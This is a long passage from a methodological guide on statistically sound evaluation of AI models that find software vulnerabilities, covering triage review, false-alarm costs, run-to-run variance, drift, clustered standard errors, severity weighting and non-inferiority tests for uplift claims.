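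Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two raters, p_e was about 0.49, so kappa was (0.86 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.73. That is respectable, but the raters still disagreed on seven of 50 warnings before they discussed them. If one arm led by three findings in a set of that size, the lead could depend on who reviewed the findings.

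Reviewing is also slow. For another part of the study, one annotator spent about 20 hours on 48 warnings, or about 25 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $42 per warning, before paying a second reviewer.

Reviewers should apply the same time limit per report and the same standard of evidence to every arm. Giving each arm the same total review time is not equivalent, because forty hours might cover all 80 reports from one arm but only a third of the 240 reports from another. If there isn't time to review everything, the evaluator should draw a random sample from each arm.

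The denominator for the share of confirmed reports includes those nobody has reviewed. Suppose an arm submits 200 reports, and reviewers pick the 50 most promising and confirm 45. Calling the arm's reports 90% valid would be misleading. The 150 unreviewed reports could all be invalid or all be valid, so the true share could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%. If reviewers had chosen the 50 at random, 90% would be a fair estimate for all 200.

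### Anthropic's 198 reports

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, human experts had reviewed 198 of its bug reports. Carlini and colleagues reported that the experts gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. They added that if those rates held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

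The condition is doubtful because Anthropic normally sent the highest-severity bugs to human triagers, and results for those bugs are weak evidence about the other findings. The agreement may also be too high if the experts saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

A larger review soon found less agreement with the model's severity ratings. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, by late May six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. If the experts had still matched the model's rating 89% of the time, they would have rated at least 89% of these findings high or critical.

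Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Nobody had yet assessed 4,450 of those findings, so the review by itself supports only a range from 1,094 to 5,544 serious vulnerabilities, though the projection may turn out to be about right.

The problem is larger for the full list of 23,019 candidates, which includes lower severities. Help Net Security reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, which is 90.8% of those reviewed and 7.5% of the full list. Anthropic could better estimate how many of the remaining 21,119 are real by having experts check a random sample of only 200. If about 90% of the sample proved real, the margin of error would be around four percentage points.

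Severity ratings need the same checking if a study weights bugs by severity. Of 27 Mythos findings with official vulnerability identifiers, 14 ended up with a different severity from the one the model had given, 13 of them lower. Only one of the model's eight "Critical" ratings was kept. The maintainers of Temporal Server, for example, lowered a rating from Critical to Low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to work out from source code alone, so the reviewers should set the severity themselves, without seeing the model's rating.

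### Where a crash settles the matter

An oracle such as AddressSanitizer can do much of the checking for memory errors, and it applies the same test to every arm's reports. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg when they published.

After an agent crashes a library, a reviewer still has to check that an attacker could get the same input there, because the agent may have called an internal function with values that no real program would pass to it. A crash also doesn't show how serious the bug is. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes past the end of the intended block of memory, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

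Requiring a crash can also miss real discoveries. In Niels Provos's work on the OpenBSD bug, Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but produced no working trigger, so it would have scored zero if a crash were required. That score is right for a claim about building attacks, but harsh for one about finding flaws for maintainers to fix.

Logic bugs are the bigger gap. In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) notes that they are getting more attention as programmers move to memory-safe languages such as Rust. His case study is site isolation, the browser feature that keeps different websites' data in separate processes. A page that gets around it can read another site's data without any illegal memory access. A fuzzer can find such a bug only if somebody has written a check for the rule it breaks.

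For some flaws, people have to supply the answers. Semgrep tests models on an access-control flaw in which changing a number in a web request brings up somebody else's record. The program runs normally, so recognising the flaw requires knowing who is supposed to see the record. Semgrep's answer key has 275 labels, each reviewed by a person, across four codebases, so the company can count what a model missed. If the labellers overlooked a flaw, though, Semgrep may count a model's correct report of it as a false alarm.

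An evaluator who counts only crashes will favour the arm that is better at finding memory bugs. It is fairer to report separate totals for bugs confirmed by a crash, by another automatic check and by human judgement.

### What false alarms do to the budget

The cost of checking findings can reverse a ranking of models. In the invented example from the section on budgets, Model A finds a certain bug in 2% of its runs at $20 per run, and Model B finds it in 0.5% of its runs at $2 per run. With $1,000 for searching, A has a 63.6% chance of finding the bug and B has a 91.8% chance.

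Now suppose that A also raises a false alarm in 2% of its runs and B in 20%, and that each false alarm costs $50 to check. A run then costs on average:

- Model A: $20 + 0.02 × $50 = $21
- Model B: $2 + 0.20 × $50 = $12

If the $1,000 has to cover everything, A gets 47 runs and B gets 83. A's chance of finding the bug is 1 − 0.98^47 = 61.3%, and B's is 1 − 0.995^83 = 34.0%. The extra cost has little effect on A, but most of B's budget goes to dismissing its false findings.

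The average cost per find makes it possible to work out where the ranking changes:

cost per find = (s + f × c) / p

Here s is the search cost of a run, f the false-alarm rate, c the cost of checking a false alarm and p the chance of finding the bug. The result is $1,050 for A and $2,400 for B. The two models break even when a check costs about $15. Below that, B is the better buy. At $50 per check, B would win only if its false-alarm rate fell below 6.5%. (Checking the real reports costs money too, but it adds the same amount per find to both models.)

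This result applies to a buyer who pays for checking. Attackers may be able to check more cheaply by trying the exploit, so B could still be the more dangerous model.

### AI agents as filters

One way to reduce the human work of checking findings is to have an AI agent do it. Xiong and Zhang tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe. They first ran four ordinary code scanners, which together flagged 1,303 of the safe programs (98.3%).

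A typical false alarm came from a program that stores a user's text and a harmless fixed text under different labels in the same container, then runs the harmless text as a command. The scanners detected that the user's text went into the container and that something came out, but they did not track the labels.

Agents then examined each warning and decided whether it was real. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called SWE-agent, which cost about 15 cents per check. It left only 6.3% of the safe programs flagged. But when Xiong and Zhang gave the same agent the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of the 1,411 it finished checking, or 22%. This rate varied widely by type of flaw. The agent dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injection flaws, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing, an outdated way of scrambling data.

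A filter like this can make two equally good models score differently. Suppose each finds 40 real bugs, but one model's are all SQL injection and the other's are all weak hashing. At those rates, the filter would keep about 40 of the first model's bugs and about six of the second's.

Results on real code varied widely. On a sample of warnings from Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold caught 28 of 30 false alarms, the best rate, but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat in the same scaffold kept all 19 real vulnerabilities in its sample but caught only 12 of 31 false alarms. On C and C++ code from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent caught 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 real vulnerabilities. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better, but an evaluator would have to measure that on the kind of code in the study.

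Even an imperfect filter can change which model wins. Suppose a nearly free filter removes 90% of the false alarms in the Model A and B example but also discards 20% of the real reports. B's runs now cost about $3 each, so $1,000 buys 333 runs, which give a 73.7% chance of a find that survives the filter. The same budget buys 49 runs of A and a 54.6% chance, so B is ahead again. This assumes the filter makes its mistakes at random. If it rejects the same bug every time, as it might with weak hashing, more runs won't help.

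Findings from both arms should go through the same filter, and reviewers should check a random sample of those it rejects from each arm. Otherwise nobody will know how many real bugs the filter rejected, or which arm found them.

### Echo's three-model test

For a team that already uses one model, the value of adding a second depends on the second model's unique finds, which are the bugs that only it reports.

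A widely reported test in November 2026 suggested that nearly all finds are unique to one model. Echo, a software security company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in one scaffold on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. The models produced 446 reports. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

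For example, one of the bugs let a 512-byte file shut down any service that used the JavaScript package to add the file to an archive. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that only Mythos found the flaw. GLM never opened that part of the code, and Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack.

Echo sells a product that runs several models together, so it has an interest in this result. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's press release on IT Business Net, ends by promoting that product. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the test has two weaknesses that matter more than the promotion.

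Echo tried to exploit only 55 of the 121 issues, those that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 kept a severe rating, 11 were exploitable but did less damage than claimed, and Echo could not exploit the other 13. If some of the 66 untested issues are false, they probably inflate the number of unique finds, because separate models are less likely to report the same false bug than the same real one. GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, wrote the exploits used to test all three models' findings.

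Also, each model searched each project only once. Two runs of the same model find different bugs, so some of the disagreement would have appeared with a single model. Suppose the code contains N bugs and three identical models each find any given bug with probability p, independently. The expected numbers are:

- found by exactly one: 3p(1 − p)²N
- found by exactly two: 3p²(1 − p)N
- found by all three: p³N

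If three independent runs of one model each have a one-in-six chance of finding each of 288 bugs (p = 1/6, N = 288), then on average 100 bugs will be found by exactly one run, 20 by exactly two and 1.3 by all three. Echo's split was 100, 20 and 1, so repeated runs of one model would produce almost exactly the pattern that Echo attributed to differences between models.

The models probably differ somewhat. Real bugs vary in difficulty, and identical models would tend to agree on the easy ones, which would produce more overlap than this simple calculation allows for. But the 100–20–1 split doesn't show how much the models differ. To find out, Echo could have run each model twice and compared the overlap between two runs of the same model with the overlap between different models.

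Echo's searches cost about $22 with GLM, $30 with Sol and $303 with Mythos. A team that had just run Mythos could add the other two for about $52, or run Sol ten times for the price of a second Mythos run. Nobody has tested which of these options would find the most new bugs.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

The overlap between two arms can also help estimate how many bugs both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

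For bugs, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers that the two arms found, m the number that both found, and N the unknown total. If the second arm is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the first arm found it, then it should find the same share of the first arm's bugs as of all bugs:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁n₂ / m

The number that neither arm found is then N − (n₁ + n₂ − m).

*CRSBench Results*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses a benchmark of 304 known vulnerabilities, so the formula can be checked against the true total. A fuzzer found 80 and an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, found 244, with 74 in common. The formula gives N = 80 × 244 / 74, or about 264. The two tools together found 250, so the formula implies that they missed about 14, but they actually missed 54.

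The formula failed because the tools did not find bugs independently. The agent found 93% of the fuzzer's bugs but only 80% of all the bugs, presumably because bugs that a fuzzer can find tend to be easier for an agent too. If p_i and q_i are the two arms' chances of finding bug i, the formula gives roughly:

N / (1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄q̄))

Here p̄ and q̄ are the average chances, and cov(p, q) is the covariance. When the same bugs are easy for both arms to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low.

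The estimated total can be far too low. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each of two tools has a 90% chance of finding any easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each tool finds 50 bugs, 41 of which the other also finds, so together they find 59. The formula gives a total of 61, which implies that about two bugs remain. In fact, 41 remain, nearly all of them hard.

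When tools specialise in different kinds of bug, the formula overestimates the total instead. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, could exploit only 8 of 54 vulnerabilities, whether it had 3 processor cores for 12 hours or 50 cores for 24. The others needed input that random changes hardly ever produce, such as a well-formed document with particular definitions. Suppose a fuzzer finds 40 memory bugs, and an agent finds two of those memory bugs and 38 logic bugs. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 2 = 800 bugs, even if the program has only 100. If neither tool can find some kind of bug, the overlap contains no information about it.

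Mistakes in triage also distort the estimate. If two arms each find 50 real bugs and share 25, the formula gives 100. Ten unnoticed false alarms in each arm would raise that to 60 × 60 / 25 = 144. The estimate also rises when reviewers fail to merge two reports of the same bug, because this lowers m, the number of shared bugs.

Project Zero's two overlap figures show how much the estimated total can change with m. If an overlap of 25% means a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities, then Fuzzilli and Big Sleep shared about 16 of 66. The formula would then give a total of 104, with 38 still undiscovered. At 60% overlap, they would have shared about 31 of 51, and the total would be 54, with only three undiscovered. V8's developers would plan very differently for three remaining vulnerabilities than for 38, so an evaluator who publishes such an estimate should give it as a range and include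 the overlap figures used to calculate it.

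## Assigning runs and estimating the difference

A model that searches the same code twice produces two different lists of flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's searches of the Conduit code, a model's average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that its two runs found in total. These shares overstate how well the runs agree, because the average must be at least 50% even if the two runs have no findings in common. The share of one run's findings that recur in the other is a better measure. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, so roughly a third of each run's findings were missing from the other.

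When each model is run only once, either model can come out ahead. Using the same runner, GLM-5.1 found 81 flaws and Kimi K2.6 found 72 in the first round, but in the second GLM-5.1 found 62 and Kimi K2.6 found 82.

Repeated scans sometimes flag a similar number of places in the code but not the same places. *The History Is the Detector* reports ten identical GPT-5-mini scans of Pillow, each of which flagged between 125 and 147 places. Together they flagged 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

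A report that recurs across runs still has to be checked, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a discovery. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on small JavaScript programs and compared the reports with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once. But all 25 runs on one program reported a database attack through a function that only writes the query to a log, and all 25 on another reported a flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that is probably real.

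Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

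### What fuzzing researchers learned

Fuzzers' results also depend on chance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found a problem in every evaluation. Seventeen didn't mention how many times they ran each fuzzer, which probably means once. Of the 15 that repeated their runs, 12 gave no measure of how much the results varied.

They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast. On one program, a single AFL run produced about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run about 800. The medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so someone comparing only those two single runs would have picked the wrong fuzzer as better. On another program, the median was 51 crashes for AFLFast and 39 for AFL, but even 30 runs of 24 hours each were too few to rule out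 chance. In one test, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24.

The advice had limited effect. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the evaluations it reviewed used the 30 runs that Klees and colleagues had recommended. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and 73% reported no measure of uncertainty. Eight papers gave one fuzzer more computing resources than another, four of them by letting the new method do some preparation before timing began.

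Another 22 papers used the Mann–Whitney test with five runs or fewer, which gave it little chance of detecting a difference. The test ranks all the runs from both tools together and checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the tools, and in two of them one tool takes the top three. Even that result happens by chance 10% of the time, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, one tool takes the top four ranks by chance in 2 of 70 cases, or 2.9%.

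*Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) also calls for significance tests and says evaluators should report an effect size as well. A common one is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one tool beats a randomly chosen run of the other.

AI evaluators can't always copy the 30 runs, because repeating Claude Opus 5's search of the Windows components in DeepBinary 30 times would cost about $294,000. They have to decide where repetition helps most, and the worked example below suggests that the money is often better spent on more programs than on more runs.

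### Run order, versions and isolation

Repeating runs averages out chance, but it doesn't remove drift, which is a change in the test conditions during the study. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, which cut one test score by 3%. By 20 April, it had reversed or fixed all three.

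Suppose an evaluator had tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in the first week of April and Opus 4.7 in the last week, both with default settings. Opus 4.6 would have run at medium effort and Opus 4.7 at extra-high, so some of the apparent uplift would have come from Claude Code. Fixing the model version would not have prevented this, because the changes were in the scaffold. Freezing the setup also means turning off the scaffold's automatic updates and setting every option explicitly.

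Providers can also change the models behind an API without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for open models. An evaluator can host open-weight models on fixed hardware to avoid this. For closed models, rerunning a few fixed tasks every day will reveal large changes.

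Drift may also have affected Galea Curmi and Wilde's data. For GPT-5.5, Composer and GLM-5.1, the first run found more flaws than the second in 21 of 24 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 3,600 times. One possible cause is the way the scaffold grouped files. In one version of the scaffold, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had 38 usable batches in the first round and 32 in the second, according to the logs. Gemma had 32 both times, and its total across all versions hardly changed (158 flaws, then 157). Claude Opus 4.8's effort setting also changed, from high to maximum, and it found 35 flaws and then 64, so that gap is not pure chance.

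The main protection against drift is to interleave the arms. For each program, the evaluator pairs one run of the new model with one run of the old, starts both together or tosses a coin for the order, and shuffles the pairs. Suppose two equally good models each find ten bugs per run for five days, then eight per run for the next five because of a server problem. If one model runs only in the first five days and the other only in the last five, the first appears better by two bugs per run. If both run equally often each day, both average nine. Interleaving can't cancel a change that affects only one model, but dated logs may show when it happened.

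Each run also needs a fresh copy of the target and its own machine or container, with no notes, caches or files from earlier runs. Arms that share a processor or an API limit can slow each other down. For each program, Klees and colleagues ran every fuzzer on the same machine and gave each run its own processor core.

A good way to test the procedure beforehand is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with two samples from the same model and therefore no true difference. If two sets of runs from the old model differ by five bugs, a five-bug lead for the new model is weak evidence that it is better.

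### Failed runs and the analysis plan

Some runs will crash, time out or stop early. Medical trials face the same problem when patients stop taking their drug. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients by the group they were assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment plan.

The choice can reverse the result. In this invented example, each model gets 50 runs, and the runs that time out find nothing.

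| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned | 50 | 50 |
| Timed out | 15 | 5 |
| Found the bug | 21 | 24 |
| Success rate, all runs as assigned | 42% | 48% |
| Success rate, completed runs only | 60% | 53% |

The as-assigned figures should be the main result, because running out of time is part of how the new model performs. Excluding its timeouts also tends to exclude the harder searches. The completed-runs figures are still worth reporting, since they suggest the new model might do better with a longer limit.

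Findings made before a timeout or a crash should count. A run that ends because the agent thinks it has finished is complete, even if it used little of its budget. If the evaluator's equipment or the provider's servers fail, both runs in the pair should restart, and someone who can't see the findings should make that decision from the error log. This rule still introduces some bias, because longer runs are more likely to hit an outage, so reruns gradually replace long searches with short ones. Publishing the number of reruns in each arm lets readers judge how much this matters.

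Evaluators can put bounds on a score when some results stay missing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. That range is wide enough to hide a four-point lead over a model that ran all 500.

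The evaluator should write these rules down before the first run, along with the main outcome, the number of runs, the method for the interval and any severity weights, because it is otherwise too easy to find a flattering comparison afterwards. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's data, adding their main treatment to GPT-5.5's minimal scaffold lowered the number of flaws found by 10 in one run and raised it by 10 in the other. (The paper's text gives −17 and +5, which also have opposite signs.) Someone free to pick any run of any version could have reported a gain of 27. The researchers had chosen their main test in advance and reported the average, which was zero.

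The plan should also limit the number of comparisons. Seven models make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest of the 21 p-values must be no greater than 0.05/21, the next smallest no greater than 0.05/20, and so on until one fails.

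### A worked estimate

This invented study has two models and six programs. Each model searches each program 50 times, and the table shows the average number of confirmed findings per run.

| Program | New model | Old model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoder | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Image library | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Encryption library | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Database | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Web framework | 25 | 16 | 9 |
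| Archive tool | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 10.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |

Subtracting within each program and then averaging the six differences gives an uplift of 3.0 bugs per program. The last step is to find out how much this average depends on which six programs were in the study.

One way to estimate the uncertainty in the average difference is to resample whole programs, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Each sample consists of six random draws from the six programs' differences, with each difference put back after it is drawn. Some samples include the web framework twice and others leave it out. There are 46,656 possible sequences of draws, and the middle 95% of their averages run from 1.0 to 5.5. *evalci* also resamples whole clusters.

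This interval is too narrow because it doesn't fully account for the uncertainty in estimating how much programs differ from only six examples. The standard formula for small samples does. The six differences have a standard deviation of 3.2, so the standard error of their average is 3.2/√6, or about 1.3. The multiplier for six observations is 2.57, which gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. A weakness of this formula is that it assumes the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the web framework's difference of 9 is far from the rest.

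A third check does not rely on that assumption. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The six differences have 64 possible combinations of signs, and 4 of these (6.25%) give an average at least as far from zero as 3.0. The new model is probably better, but the evidence is not conclusive. With only five programs, this percentage could never be below 6.25%, however large the differences.

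The web framework supplies half of the total difference, and without it the average uplift is 1.8. An evaluator should report this too.

### Why 600 runs are not 600 observations

The study's 600 runs are not 600 independent results, because 100 of them are on the same video decoder. Those 100 runs show very precisely how the models compare on that decoder, but they contain no information about a seventh program. If repeated runs on the same program have a standard deviation of 2 bugs, treating all 600 runs as independent wrongly gives an interval of 1.9 to 4.1, less than a third as wide as −0.4 to 6.4.

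The standard error of the average difference is:

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/m) / n]

Here n is the number of programs, m is the number of runs per model on each program, σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, and τ is the standard deviation, across programs, of the true difference between the models. Increasing m shrinks only the second term. In the example, τ is about 3.2 and σ is 2.

| Programs | Runs per model on each | Total runs | Standard error |
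|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 60 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 50 | 600 | 1.32 |
| 24 | 5 | 240 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 0.55 |

Making ten times as many runs on the same six programs hardly reduces the error, while spreading 120 runs over 60 programs cuts it by more than half. A few repeats are still worthwhile, because a single run of a model on a program can't show how much its results vary there. If only the six programs matter, for instance because they are the only ones a buyer owns, τ drops out and the interval is about 2.7 to 3.3.

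Mistakes of this kind appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a supposed 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

Findings within one run can also be linked. In the Pillow scans, an agent judged possible bugs in small batches. *The History Is the Detector* reports that changes in its verdicts were strongly correlated within a batch (0.71) and uncorrelated between batches. A change in how the agent judged one batch could therefore add or remove several findings at once.

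Subtracting within each program also makes the estimate much more precise. The web framework has many bugs for both models to find and the encryption library has few, but the subtraction removes this shared variation. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and compared two separate lists of six averages, the standard error would be 4.0 instead of 1.3. An unpaired comparison would need about nine times as many programs to reach the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for paired and clustered standard errors and recommends publishing the pairwise differences.

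For three or more AI models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of an effect for the AI model, an effect for the group of related questions (here, each program), and random noise. Its simplest form assumes that a program raises or lowers every AI model's score by the same amount. In the example, the new model's lead varies from 0 to 9 across programs, so the analysis would need an extra term for each combination of AI model and program.

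### Rare and severe bugs

An average bug count can hide the most important finding. Suppose Model A finds 20 minor bugs in every run. Model B finds 15, but in one run out of 20 it also finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine. Model A averages almost five more bugs per run, though many attackers would prefer Model B. In a study with ten runs of each model, Model B has a 60% chance of never finding the severe flaw.

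Evaluators should report severe findings separately, as the chance of finding at least one within a stated budget. Finding none in a small number of runs is only weak evidence that a model can't find any. A model that finds no severe bug in 50 independent runs could still find one in up to about 6% of runs.

Clustering matters even more for rare events. In Anthropic's April crash test, Mythos Preview achieved ten full hijacks and the two older models achieved none. If all three models were equally capable and the hijacks were independent, the chance that Mythos Preview would achieve all ten would be about one in 59,000. But the roughly 7,000 entry points belonged to only about a thousand projects. If the ten hijacks came from three projects, and those within each project succeeded or failed together, the chance would be one in 27.

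Severity weights combine everything into one score, but the choice of weights can decide the winner. By plain count, GLM-5.3 leads GPT-5.6 Luna in Galea Curmi and Wilde's data by 121 flaws per run to 105.5. By critical and high-severity flaws alone, Luna leads by 60.5 to 57. If each severe flaw counts w times as much as any other, the scores are:

- GLM-5.3: 57w + 64
- GPT-5.6 Luna: 60.5w + 45

Luna ranks above GLM-5.3 only when w is greater than about 5.4, so someone who thinks a severe flaw is worth three ordinary ones should prefer GLM-5.3, and Luna is the better choice if it is worth ten. Luna's lead of 3.5 severe flaws is small for a study with two runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde also warn that models usually overstate severity. The evaluator should fix one set of weights in the plan, publish the count at each severity level, and report the weight at which the ranking changes.

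## Testing whether one model is no worse than another

Nobody can test a claim that two models are about equally good until someone says how large a difference would make it false. For example, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes that open-weight model's cyber capabilities as "similar" to those of Opus 4.6. AISI agreed for its narrow tasks, but on its longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6.

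### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an old model builds a working exploit in 6 of 20 attempts and a new one in 3 of 20. The new model's success rate is 15 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from −40 to +10. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a drop of 40 points, so the data are very weak evidence that the two models are equal.

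With 2,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval would run from −17.5 to −12.5, which would show a clear difference between the models. Small studies rarely find a significant difference even when one exists, so someone who wants two models to look alike can run very few attempts.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 attempts per model, a difference between 50.0% and 50.5% is statistically significant, but few users would care about it.

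### Four claims and their intervals

To support a claim that two models perform similarly, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference between their results lies within it. Let U be the new model's result minus the comparator's, M the largest shortfall a user would accept, and H the largest gain that would still be harmless. The null hypothesis is the statement that the evaluator needs evidence to reject.

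| Claim about the new model | Null hypothesis | Claim to establish | Where the 95% interval for U must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority: it is better | U ≤ 0 | U > 0 | Entirely above 0 |
| Non-inferiority: it is not meaningfully worse | U ≤ −M | U > −M | Entirely above −M |
| Equivalence: it is neither meaningfully worse nor meaningfully better | U ≤ −M or U ≥ M | −M < U < M | Entirely between −M and M |
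| No meaningful uplift: any gain is too small to matter | U ≥ H | U < H | Entirely below H |

(Many statisticians accept a 90% interval for equivalence, which allows a 5% error rate on each side. The 95% interval is stricter.)

One result can support several of these claims. The next table uses invented intervals, with M and H both set at 5 points. "No" means the study has not shown the claim to be true, not that it has shown it to be false.

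| Interval for U, in points | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | No meaningful uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 to +12 | No | No | No | No |
| −1 to +3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +2 to +9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the interval runs from −4 to −1, the new model is clearly worse but still counts as non-inferior. The FDA includes a case like this among its examples and warns that it uses the word in a special sense. A non-inferior drug has been shown to work, but not necessarily as well as the drug it was tested against.

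An evaluator can plan to test non-inferiority and then superiority in one study, since both tests use the same interval. Choosing the non-inferiority margin after failing to show superiority is not legitimate, because the evaluator could always pick a margin just wide enough to show non-inferiority.

### The burden of proof in a safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model would give attackers no meaningful uplift over the models they can already download. An ordinary superiority test starts by assuming there is no uplift, so a developer who runs 20 attempts with each model and finds no significant difference can appear to have proved the claim with a study too small to support it.

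The burden of proof should be reversed for this claim. The evaluator assumes that the uplift is at least H and drops that assumption only if the upper end of the interval falls below H. A small study has a wide interval, which is less likely to fall below H, so the developer has a reason to pay for more attempts.

The evaluator should base H on an estimate of harm. For example, suppose the attackers of concern can make 200 exploit attempts a year, and defenders could cope with four more working exploits a year than they face now. H is then 4/200, or 2 percentage points. Every number here is debatable, so the evaluator should publish the calculation and let critics substitute their own numbers.

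Drug regulation is less helpful for choosing the margin than for the arithmetic. FDA's guidance covers showing that a drug works, and it explicitly excludes using non-inferiority studies to evaluate safety. It sets the margin as a share of the comparator's benefit, which would make no sense for harm. If a dangerous public model already helps attackers a lot, adding half that much help again could still be serious.

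### Setting the margin

The FDA sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the comparator's entire effect over a placebo. Non-inferiority trials usually have no placebo group, often because leaving patients untreated would be unethical, so researchers have to estimate M1 from earlier trials. M2 is the part of that effect they are willing to lose, which they choose using clinical judgement. A new drug that is worse than the comparator by less than M1 still has some effect, and if the difference is also less than M2, it keeps enough of the benefit to be worth using.

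For bug finding, an older model or the tools a team already has can serve as the placebo. Suppose a comparator model finds 12 more flaws per program than the team's fuzzers, with a 95% interval from 8 to 16. The cautious choice for M1 is the low end, 8 flaws. Suppose also that a cheaper model would save the team $10,000 per program and the team values each flaw at $2,000. Losing five flaws per program would cancel the saving, so M2 should be no more than 5.

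If the team valued each flaw at only $1,000, it would break even if the model found ten fewer flaws than the comparator. The margin still couldn't be more than eight, because a model that finds eight fewer might be no better than the fuzzers.

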